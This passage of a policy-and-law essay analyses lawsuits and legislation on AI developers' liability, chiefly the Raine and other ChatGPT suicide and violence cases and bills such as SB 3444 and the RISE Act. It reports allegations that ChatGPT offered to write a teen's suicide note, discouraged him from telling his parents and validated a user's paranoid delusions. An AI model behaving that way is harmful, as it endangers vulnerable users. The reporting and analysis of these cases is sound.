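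OpenAI also cited three rules in its terms that Raine appeared to have broken. Users under 18 need a parent's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its protections. Edelson called it amazing that the company would accuse the boy of violating its terms. His reaction is understandable for the first two rules, since OpenAI did not verify parents' consent and a ban on self-harm does not help a person in crisis.

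The rule against bypassing protections gives OpenAI a better argument, because someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard has done what its maker tried to prevent. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions. His parents agree that he got past the warnings, but say he only had to give harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. They also allege that OpenAI's rulebook told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant, which would mean that OpenAI designed its safeguard to accept such reasons.

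According to TechSpot, OpenAI also said that Raine had told ChatGPT about risk factors that went back years before he first used it, including recurring suicidal thoughts that began when he was 11. His family says he came to ChatGPT for help with homework and gradually began to confide in it. Both accounts may be true. His history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI learned about that history from his conversations with ChatGPT, which suggests that its system had information it could have acted on.

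Both sides rely on message counts. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times. The family's original complaint said that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine, while ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Neither side's figures prove much by themselves, and some of ChatGPT's mentions were presumably part of its advice to get help. The transcripts should show whether ChatGPT refused to go further after giving that advice or carried on with the conversation, which matters more than the counts. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and in December 2025 it reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

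In its answer, OpenAI also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress" and Raine's own failure to heed warnings or get help. It pointed to messages in which he said that he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. Edelson accused OpenAI of trying "to find fault in everyone else", and said that ChatGPT had steered Raine away from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If that is right, ChatGPT encouraged the silence that OpenAI is relying on in its defence.

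This is the OpenAI argument that most resembles the tobacco companies' closing arguments, in which lawyers used what relatives knew as evidence for the company. OpenAI's lawyers also asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended their son's funeral, and for eulogies, photographs and videos from the service, according to Futurism. The lawyers may have wanted to learn who knew about his distress, which is relevant to their case, but the requests also put a grieving family's conduct under examination. Still, there is much less evidence about OpenAI's approach than about the tobacco companies', which is documented across 159 trials and in a written strategy. The evidence about OpenAI is mostly one early filing and some document requests, and the company has not yet addressed a jury.

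Edelson said that OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", when, he alleges, ChatGPT gave the boy a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. Causation may be the hardest part of the family's case. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's suicide, because they saw it as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causes. But California law requires the Raines to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, not that it was the only cause.

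OpenAI also defended its own conduct, saying that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had passed thorough mental health testing before release. Edelson says the company rushed it to market without full testing. If the records support OpenAI, they will be a much stronger defence against a charge of carelessness than its terms of use.

The last defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. If a reader posts a libel under a newspaper's online article, the injured person can generally sue the reader but not the newspaper. OpenAI argues that the law bars the Raines' claims. The family says its case is about OpenAI's own decisions, and calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". A law firm's analysis, *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal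 Matters*, points out that courts built the immunity around publishing, not design, and that extending it to text written by a program would protect the program's creators from almost everything. Much like the clause in OpenAI's terms that makes users responsible for output, this defence relies on the idea that the words are somebody else's. The weakness in both is that OpenAI's own model wrote them.

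### When the victim is not the user

A company cannot blame a victim for misusing a product that the victim was not using. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn. OpenAI relies here on how little it could have learned from its logs, whereas in the Raine case it relies on how much the user told ChatGPT about himself. Both positions may be correct, since the two users may have revealed very different things.

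The duty argument is serious. American law does not usually require people to protect someone from another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator. A duty to warn would also oblige OpenAI to decide which of a vast number of angry or morbid conversations to report, and to whom, and it would sometimes report harmless users, such as novelists, to the police. The argument is much weaker, however, when the company has already flagged an account as dangerous.

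A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as psychologically disturbed and dangerous, then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. According to her complaint of 9 April, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The next day, its human safety team allegedly reviewed the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting, and restored it.

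Doe also says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police eventually arrested him, and he faced four felony charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. After she sued, OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts.

If Doe proves these allegations, OpenAI will not be able to defend itself as it did in the Florida State University case, because it will have had a warning from its own software, a review by its own staff and a complaint from the person in danger. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for restoring the account, since automated flags are often wrong and "Mass Casualty Weapons" does not suggest stalking. Doe's later report is harder to explain away, because in it she told the company who was at risk and from whom.

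In another set of cases, the defence changes with the plaintiff. In August 2025 Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes claims that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the federal suit to proceed alongside the state suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

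Both suits concern the same conversations. OpenAI can argue against Soelberg's estate that he misused ChatGPT and that his own crime caused the deaths. It can still blame him in the suit by the estate of his mother, Adams, and a jury might assign him most of the fault, but OpenAI would have no misuse by Adams to cite in its defence.

### How courts test misuse

In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that the misuse was unforeseeable and that it was the sole cause of the injury. OpenAI would have difficulty proving either in the Raine case. Its terms banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, its software scored messages for self-harm, and its model gave out crisis hotline numbers. Each of these is evidence that the company expected suicidal people to use the product.

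A company that foresees a danger and deals with it well still has a good defence when its precautions are used against it in this way, because it can argue that its design was reasonable. OpenAI could also accept that it expected conversations about suicide but argue that it could not have expected a user to disguise his purpose so persistently. The jury would then have to decide how surprising it is for a teenager in distress to hide the reason for his questions.

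In its answer, OpenAI also blames Raine's earlier risk factors and other people's failure to respond to his distress, which makes it hard to show that misuse was the sole cause. This is not a mistake, because lawyers may plead inconsistent defences and choose between them later. But it suggests that OpenAI can realistically hope to use the misuse defence to reduce damages under comparative fault, rather than to avoid liability, since comparative fault doesn't require misuse to be unforeseeable or the only cause. Even then, California juries should judge a 16-year-old's carelessness by what a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience would have done, not by an adult's standard.

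The terms may also not bind a minor. California's Family Code generally allows people to cancel a contract they made as minors, before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor has died, the heirs or personal representative can cancel it. The Raines might therefore be able to cancel any contract between their son and OpenAI, including the clause about using ChatGPT at his sole risk. It is awkward for OpenAI to argue both that he was not allowed to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and that the contract for using it bound him. His parents are also suing in their own right, and their son's promise does not obviously limit those claims.

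OpenAI could still argue misuse if the contract were cancelled. It could say that it had told users not to do certain things and that Raine did them anyway, just as a toolmaker can rely on a warning label without having a contract with the person who ignored it. The terms would then count only as a warning, and the jury could ask whether a teenager was likely to have read it.

### From *Garcia* to the coordinated California cases

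In October 2024, a Florida mother filed the first American lawsuit blaming an AI company for a death. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, and she sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment.

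In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge decided only that the suit could survive a motion to dismiss, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective, whether it caused the boy's death or how much his own conduct mattered. A *Politico* writer called the decision AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", according to the slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), but that was premature.

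Most of the important rulings against OpenAI will probably come from San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 a judge there grouped 12 cases so that one court could manage them together. They included the Raines' case, which was filed months before most of the others. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, which gave OpenAI the delay it had already requested in a separate motion.

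The lawyers who asked for coordination wrote that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. A single judge can rule once on shared questions such as Section 230, which saves money and avoids contradictory decisions. But the suits do not become a class action, so each plaintiff still has to prove how ChatGPT affected a particular person. The history and choices of individual users will therefore matter, as they did in the Florida tobacco trials.

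Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. No jury had yet heard the Raine case, and the court had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

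OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Winning that argument would help OpenAI significantly, because the families would then have to prove that the company was careless. The litigation would continue, since the Raines and many of the other families also claim negligence, but misuse would play a different role. The demanding test of whether unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause applies only under strict liability. In a negligence case, the two sides would mostly argue about how to divide the fault.

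One of the newest cases will test how far OpenAI can rely on a user's history. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These claims are the plaintiff's, and a teenager can hide distress from everyone around him. If the claims are proven, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier risk factors, and the court will have to examine the conversations more closely.

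### The states' charge of false assurance

State attorneys general have taken a different approach that makes users' behaviour less relevant. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, after the allegations about the Florida State University gunman, and sued in June under the state's consumer protection law and common law. The attorney general seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

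On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits of their own. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe without good grounds, when they were harmful. The states give examples involving suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and emphasise what OpenAI told parents. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

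Misuse is a poor defence against a charge of deception. If a company tells parents that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers and knows that it is not, the statement is misleading whether or not a teenager later breaks the rules. OpenAI is more likely to argue that its statements were true, that they were too general for anyone to rely on, or that it had warned people about the risks. For the last argument, it would use the disclaimers in its terms and under its chatbot's answers as evidence. The states could reply that a warning in the small print does not correct a reassuring public message.

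The states' evidence looks stronger where they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, which a parent might well check before letting a child use it. They also cite OpenAI's former commitment to non-profit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. These may damage its reputation, but few parents would have chosen a homework helper because of them. The eight October suits also share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones. Together with Florida's suit, they put similar claims before nine state courts, which may rule differently.

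### What the social media cases settle

The states' suits closely follow their earlier ones against Meta, and the private plaintiffs have borrowed from social media litigation too. In 2023 a California judge dismissed product liability claims against several social media companies but allowed a negligence claim against all of them and a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. The companies argued that Section 230 barred the claims. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the court rejected that argument again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

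In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held prominent social media companies liable for harm to young users, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes. That summer, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case by several states accusing Meta of deliberately making its products addictive, and set a trial for August, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month.

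These cases show that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a company from claims about its own design decisions, and that juries will sometimes hold such companies liable. They also show that plaintiffs can win without persuading a court that software is a product, because they can sue for negligence instead. This helps the families suing OpenAI. Section 230 should in principle be a better defence for social media companies, which mostly carry other people's posts, than for a company whose model writes the text.

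The verdicts do not bind the judges in the chatbot cases, and each depended on evidence about particular companies and young people. The claims also differ. Social media plaintiffs had to base their claims on the platforms' features rather than on what other users had posted. In the chatbot cases, the strongest evidence is often what the chatbot wrote, which raises free speech questions that the *Garcia* judge answered only provisionally. Meta's settlement resolves even less, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and a settlement includes no finding about who caused a harm or how much of the blame belongs to the user.

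## Lobbying over who carries the legal duty

Courts apply a company's existing legal duties, but the company can also lobby to change them. Its lobbying is good evidence of whether it proposes user responsibility as a substitute for a rule, because a company responding to a bill or consultation has to explain which rules it wants.

### What alcohol and gambling companies told parliaments

British alcohol and gambling companies have told Parliament that only a small minority of their customers come to harm, and that the government should help those people instead of restricting everyone. *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations* (Bhuptani, Boniface and colleagues, 2023) compared what the two industries wrote to two House of Lords inquiries, one on alcohol licensing in 2016–17 and one on gambling in 2019–20. The alcohol inquiry received 161 written responses, 19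 of them from the industry, and the gambling inquiry received 98, 28 of them from the industry. One researcher sorted the arguments into themes and two colleagues checked the results.

Alcohol and gambling companies wrote that most people drink or gamble responsibly, without defining "responsibly". The gambling companies recommended treatment, education for young people and technology that identifies problem gamblers or helps them exclude themselves from betting sites. Most companies in both industries opposed measures that would affect every customer, such as a minimum price for alcohol or further limits on gambling advertisements. The Wine and Spirit Trade Association objected that a higher minimum price was "not a targeted measure" and would do little to change the heaviest drinkers' habits.

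That objection has some basis, since a minimum price does make careful drinkers pay more. But to show that targeted measures are enough, the companies would have to show both that few people are harmed and that those measures prevent about as much harm as taxes and limits on marketing and availability. Bhuptani and colleagues cite good evidence that these broader measures work, while the experiments on British gambling slogans found no such benefit.

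Companies also blamed one another. Pubs pointed to supermarkets, whose customers drink at home without supervision, and casinos and betting shops pointed to online gambling. Each usually argued that new rules should apply to someone else, though the companies did accept some general measures, including a minimum age of 18 for lotteries. The study cannot show why companies chose these arguments or whether they changed any policy. Two of its authors work for the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which favours stricter alcohol policy.

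Hancock, Ralph and Martino (2018), in *Applying Corporate Political Activity (CPA) analysis to Australian gambling industry submissions*, tested whether gambling companies lobby as tobacco companies did. They used a list of tactics that other researchers had compiled from 48 articles about the tobacco industry's resistance to marketing rules. It groups them under six strategies, such as shaping the evidence, building alliances and proposing a weaker policy in place of a stronger one. In 2013, an Australian parliamentary inquiry received 52 submissions about betting advertisements in televised sport. Two researchers independently compared the list with six of these, which came from gambling companies and their associations.

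Hancock and colleagues found all six strategies, but some of the matches are loose. They counted any submission as direct lobbying, so a charity that wrote to the inquiry would have counted too. Financial incentives originally meant gifts or jobs for influential people, but they counted a statement by the betting company Tabcorp that it employed about 3,000 people. Their finding on weaker policies is more convincing, because all six submissions argued that the industry's own codes made new advertising rules unnecessary. The reforms that followed banned the promotion of live odds during matches but left most gambling advertisements alone.

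Other industries have made similar offers. *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy* (Hoe, Weiger and colleagues, 2022) examined 59 reviews of research on tobacco, alcohol and soft drink companies. Nine described offers of voluntary self-regulation. Two, both about tobacco, described preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Companies gain from preemption when the higher level's rules are weaker or do not exist.

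The effect of such lobbying on policymakers' views is harder to determine. For *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health*, de Lacy-Vawdon, Vandenberg and Livingstone (2023) interviewed 20 politicians, regulators, lobbyists, researchers and others with experience of the Australian food, alcohol and gambling industries. Researchers and journalists tended to describe the industries as powerful, while industry representatives played this down. Yet when the interviewees discussed solutions, they emphasised education, consumer freedom and personal choice. They may have absorbed the industries' message or may hold a common view that happens to suit the industries.

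### Google's case for duties on deployers

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) recommended that any law on high-risk AI separate the roles of developers, deployers and users, and hold whoever has the most control over a step responsible and liable for it. Google applied this principle to misuse, writing, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

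The principle is reasonable, and close to the idea that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most easily. Google points out that a developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model and may never deal with the deployer's customers. If a bank builds a loan adviser on Google's model, for example, the bank knows who is applying and what happens to them. Google also accepts that developers should give deployers the documentation they need to obey the law.

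But the sentence about misuse does not follow from the principle. Google trains its models and also runs the Gemini app, so when someone misuses Gemini there is no separate deployer, and Google controls nearly everything except the prompt. Even when there is a deployer, only the developer can train the model to refuse a dangerous request. If responsibility depends on control, as Google argues, a developer should have some responsibility for misuse it could have foreseen and made harder.

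Deployers can meet their duties only if developers give them the means, so a developer that doesn't has a weak case that deployers should manage the risks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, examined how several developers, including Google and Meta, handled safety when other companies built on their models. It found that none had the comprehensive measures the think tank itself had recommended, though some had safety requirements in limited areas. Its priorities included a way for end users to report problems, content safety tools and better documentation for deployers.

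Google also favored voluntary measures in its submission, as the older industries did in theirs. It asked for voluntary technical evaluations of major AI risks and opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or help people defeat safeguards. It wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable ("frontier") models. It did support government work on national security risks, including testing by a developer's home government.

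Google's request for AI education looks less like deflection than the gambling companies' proposal to teach young people to gamble safely. That proposal made customers responsible for avoiding the product's dangers. Google asked for "foundational AI skills" mainly because AI will change people's jobs, and workers may well need those skills no matter how safe the models are.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

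Google wants regulation to focus on specific applications and build on each sector's existing rules. It notes, for example, that automatic spelling correction carries much less risk than AI in an emergency room. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a related reason when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, and he objected that it covered those models whether or not anyone was using them in a risky setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill.

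The best argument for regulating how models are used is that the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A nurse may need to know what quantity of a medicine is fatal, and the same answer could help someone in crisis to die. If the law made developers prevent every harmful use of a general-purpose model, they might block the nurse as well. A medical regulator already knows what nurses need and can set rules for hospital software without affecting the model's other uses. Under rules on uses, small developers also would not have to predict everything people might do with a model they release.

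The best argument against relying on such rules is that some faults are in the model, which only the developer can change. If a model tends to agree with users who have delusions, a thousand deployers could each write instructions and add filters to counter this, but some would do it badly. The developer could reduce the tendency once for all of them. Rules on uses also come too late for the worst harms, since punishing someone for building a biological weapon does not undo an attack.

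Tracing a harm to one use can be difficult too. *Google’s AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, a Tech Policy Press essay, argues that most existing laws look for a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. Harm from AI may instead build up across several companies' data, software and decisions. The essay's example is a newsroom that loses readers because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting. The newsroom may not deserve compensation for that loss, but someone wrongly refused a loan would find it just as hard to prove their case.

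Legislators can regulate both the uses of AI and the underlying models. Rules on uses are better for risks that depend on the setting, and rules on models are better for faults that would appear in every product built on the model. A developer that argues for rules on uses is deflecting responsibility only if it also resists any duty to fix faults that nobody else can fix. Google came close to resisting any such duty when it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models.

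### Bills to limit developers' liability

Some American bills would go further and protect developers from lawsuits. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate. It would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Lummis said in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would be "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

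In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including those that users cannot normally see, and tell professionals about known failures. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have 30 days to update the documents after finding a serious new failure. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

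This arrangement is better than the one in most consumer contracts, because the person who must check the output is trained to do so and would get information from the developer. The man who asked a chatbot about painkillers would keep any claims he has now, since no professional was involved. If his doctor had asked the chatbot instead, the man could sue the doctor but usually not the developer.

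If the doctor was careful, an injured patient could bear the whole loss even when the developer was careless. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose for a rare combination of medicines, and a competent doctor would not have noticed. The doctor was not negligent, so the patient probably cannot recover damages from the doctor, and the developer is immune. The immunity covers errors whose harm "a reasonable developer could foresee", and a developer loses it only through recklessness, willful misconduct or a failure to meet the bill's conditions.

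The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, six months after it was supposed to take effect.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected AI developers from liability when their models contributed to a catastrophe. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported. The protection would have applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

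Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind. SB 3444 would have protected a developer that carelessly skipped a routine safety test. Victims could still have sued the attacker, but the attacker would be unlikely to have a billion dollars to pay in damages.

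One argument for limiting such liability is that a single disaster could bankrupt a developer, and insurers might refuse to cover it. American law limits the liability of nuclear power companies for similar reasons, but it also makes them buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund so there is money for victims. SB 3444 called for developers to publish a plan, and Munis reported that the bill had no means of enforcing it.

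OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in April, because the shield was the bill's central provision and a spokesperson had defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while letting people use the technology.

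### How current laws divide the duty

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. Its rules for uses apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The company that puts such a system on the market must assess and reduce the risks from its intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An employer that uses the system also has duties, including following the instructions and assigning trained people to oversee it. People who use AI for personal purposes do not have those duties.

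The Act also requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, so the employer has the duty to provide this form of AI literacy. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies and governments had argued over these rules. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself but could be put to high-risk uses, *TIME* reported the following year. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy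 called for regulating applications and letting model developers follow codes of conduct. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code for complying with the Act's rules on models, while Meta refused.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, which the AI Act generally does not. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can therefore claim without proving that the maker was careless. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. The maker cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service. If the user was also at fault, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

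The man who took the wrong dose might have a good claim under these rules, but lawyers will argue about whether a chatbot's answer is a product. The directive does not count information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper column was not a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company might compare its answers to that column. The man could reply that the fault is in the software that produced the answer, which is a more natural description of a system that writes a new reply for each user.

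Victims who cannot use the directive may have to rely on national negligence law. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to users as well as developers, so a programmer whose coding agent deletes a client's database cannot escape a claim by saying that the agent acted alone. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault, so OpenAI's arguments about Adam Raine's conduct do not depend on the defence that the law removes.

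SB 243, another California law that took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for stopping the chatbot from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, although the reminders still depend on the child acting on them. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

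The trade group TechNet opposed an early version of SB 243. Common Sense Media, which backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of causing certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies lobbied against AB 1064, and Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a complete ban on minors using the chatbots.

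| Law or bill | Who has the main duty | How it treats misuse or fault by the user | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply models and high-risk systems | Suppliers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse | Rules on models in force; Commission proposed delaying high-risk rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Courts may reduce or refuse compensation | Covers products put on the market after 9 December |
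| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defendants may still argue comparative fault | In force |
| California SB 243 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | No special rule | In force |
| RISE Act | Licensed professionals | The professional answers for relying on the AI | In committee in June 2026 |

### Congress and the state laws

Congress may override some state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported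 that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Developers have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since they usually offer the same model in every state and conflicting rules would be costly. But preemption leaves people less protected if Congress removes state duties without creating equivalents. The distinction between uses and models would also matter in court. SB 243, which covers a particular kind of product, might survive under the House draft's wording, while state laws about how developers test their models probably would not.

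Other proposals would give developers more responsibility. By September, senators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

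In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people such as the women in the Grok photographs, who never agreed to a developer's terms. The same month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make both the developer and the operator of an AI agent civilly and criminally liable if it hacks computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). So neither party in Congress is united behind limiting developers' liability.

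### Developers that supported duties on themselves

AI developers have sometimes asked for binding rules, which is the best evidence against the claim that they generally deflect responsibility for safety. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law in 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

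OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours (24 if lives are at immediate risk), and pay for an independent audit every year. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

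The annual audits go beyond what California requires. An earlier version of SB 53 included them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law did not. In Illinois, TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a fair concern about a young profession. TechNet's objection also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a duty that part of their industry resisted.

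Under the law, auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the law, pointed out that a company could follow its plan and still release something risky. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it does not help a family sue over one person's death.

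Anthropic also supported SB 3261, another Illinois bill, which would have helped such families by making developers liable if their model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. Munis reported this support in April 2026, the same week that Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Anthropic's consumer terms cap what it will pay most users, so it supported greater liability to injured children than it accepts toward customers in its American contract.

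OpenAI accepted duties towards children as well. In a letter to Newsom about California's SB 1119, it supported requirements to determine users' ages, address risks before offering a product to young people and undergo independent audits. It also wanted protections for users aged 13 to 17 to apply automatically. OpenAI had already introduced many of these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, so complying with the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them. But an enforceable duty is still more useful to parents than a voluntary feature, because required audits would let a regulator find and correct problems like the age-estimation failures in the Youth AI Safety Institute's October test.

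These positions differ from those of the alcohol and gambling companies, most of which told the House of Lords that they opposed rules affecting all customers. However, developers' support has been inconsistent. Two years after Altman proposed licences, he and other executives urged the Senate to take a hands-off approach. In April 2026 OpenAI was backing SB 3444 while its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told an Illinois committee that the state could help lead on safety rules.

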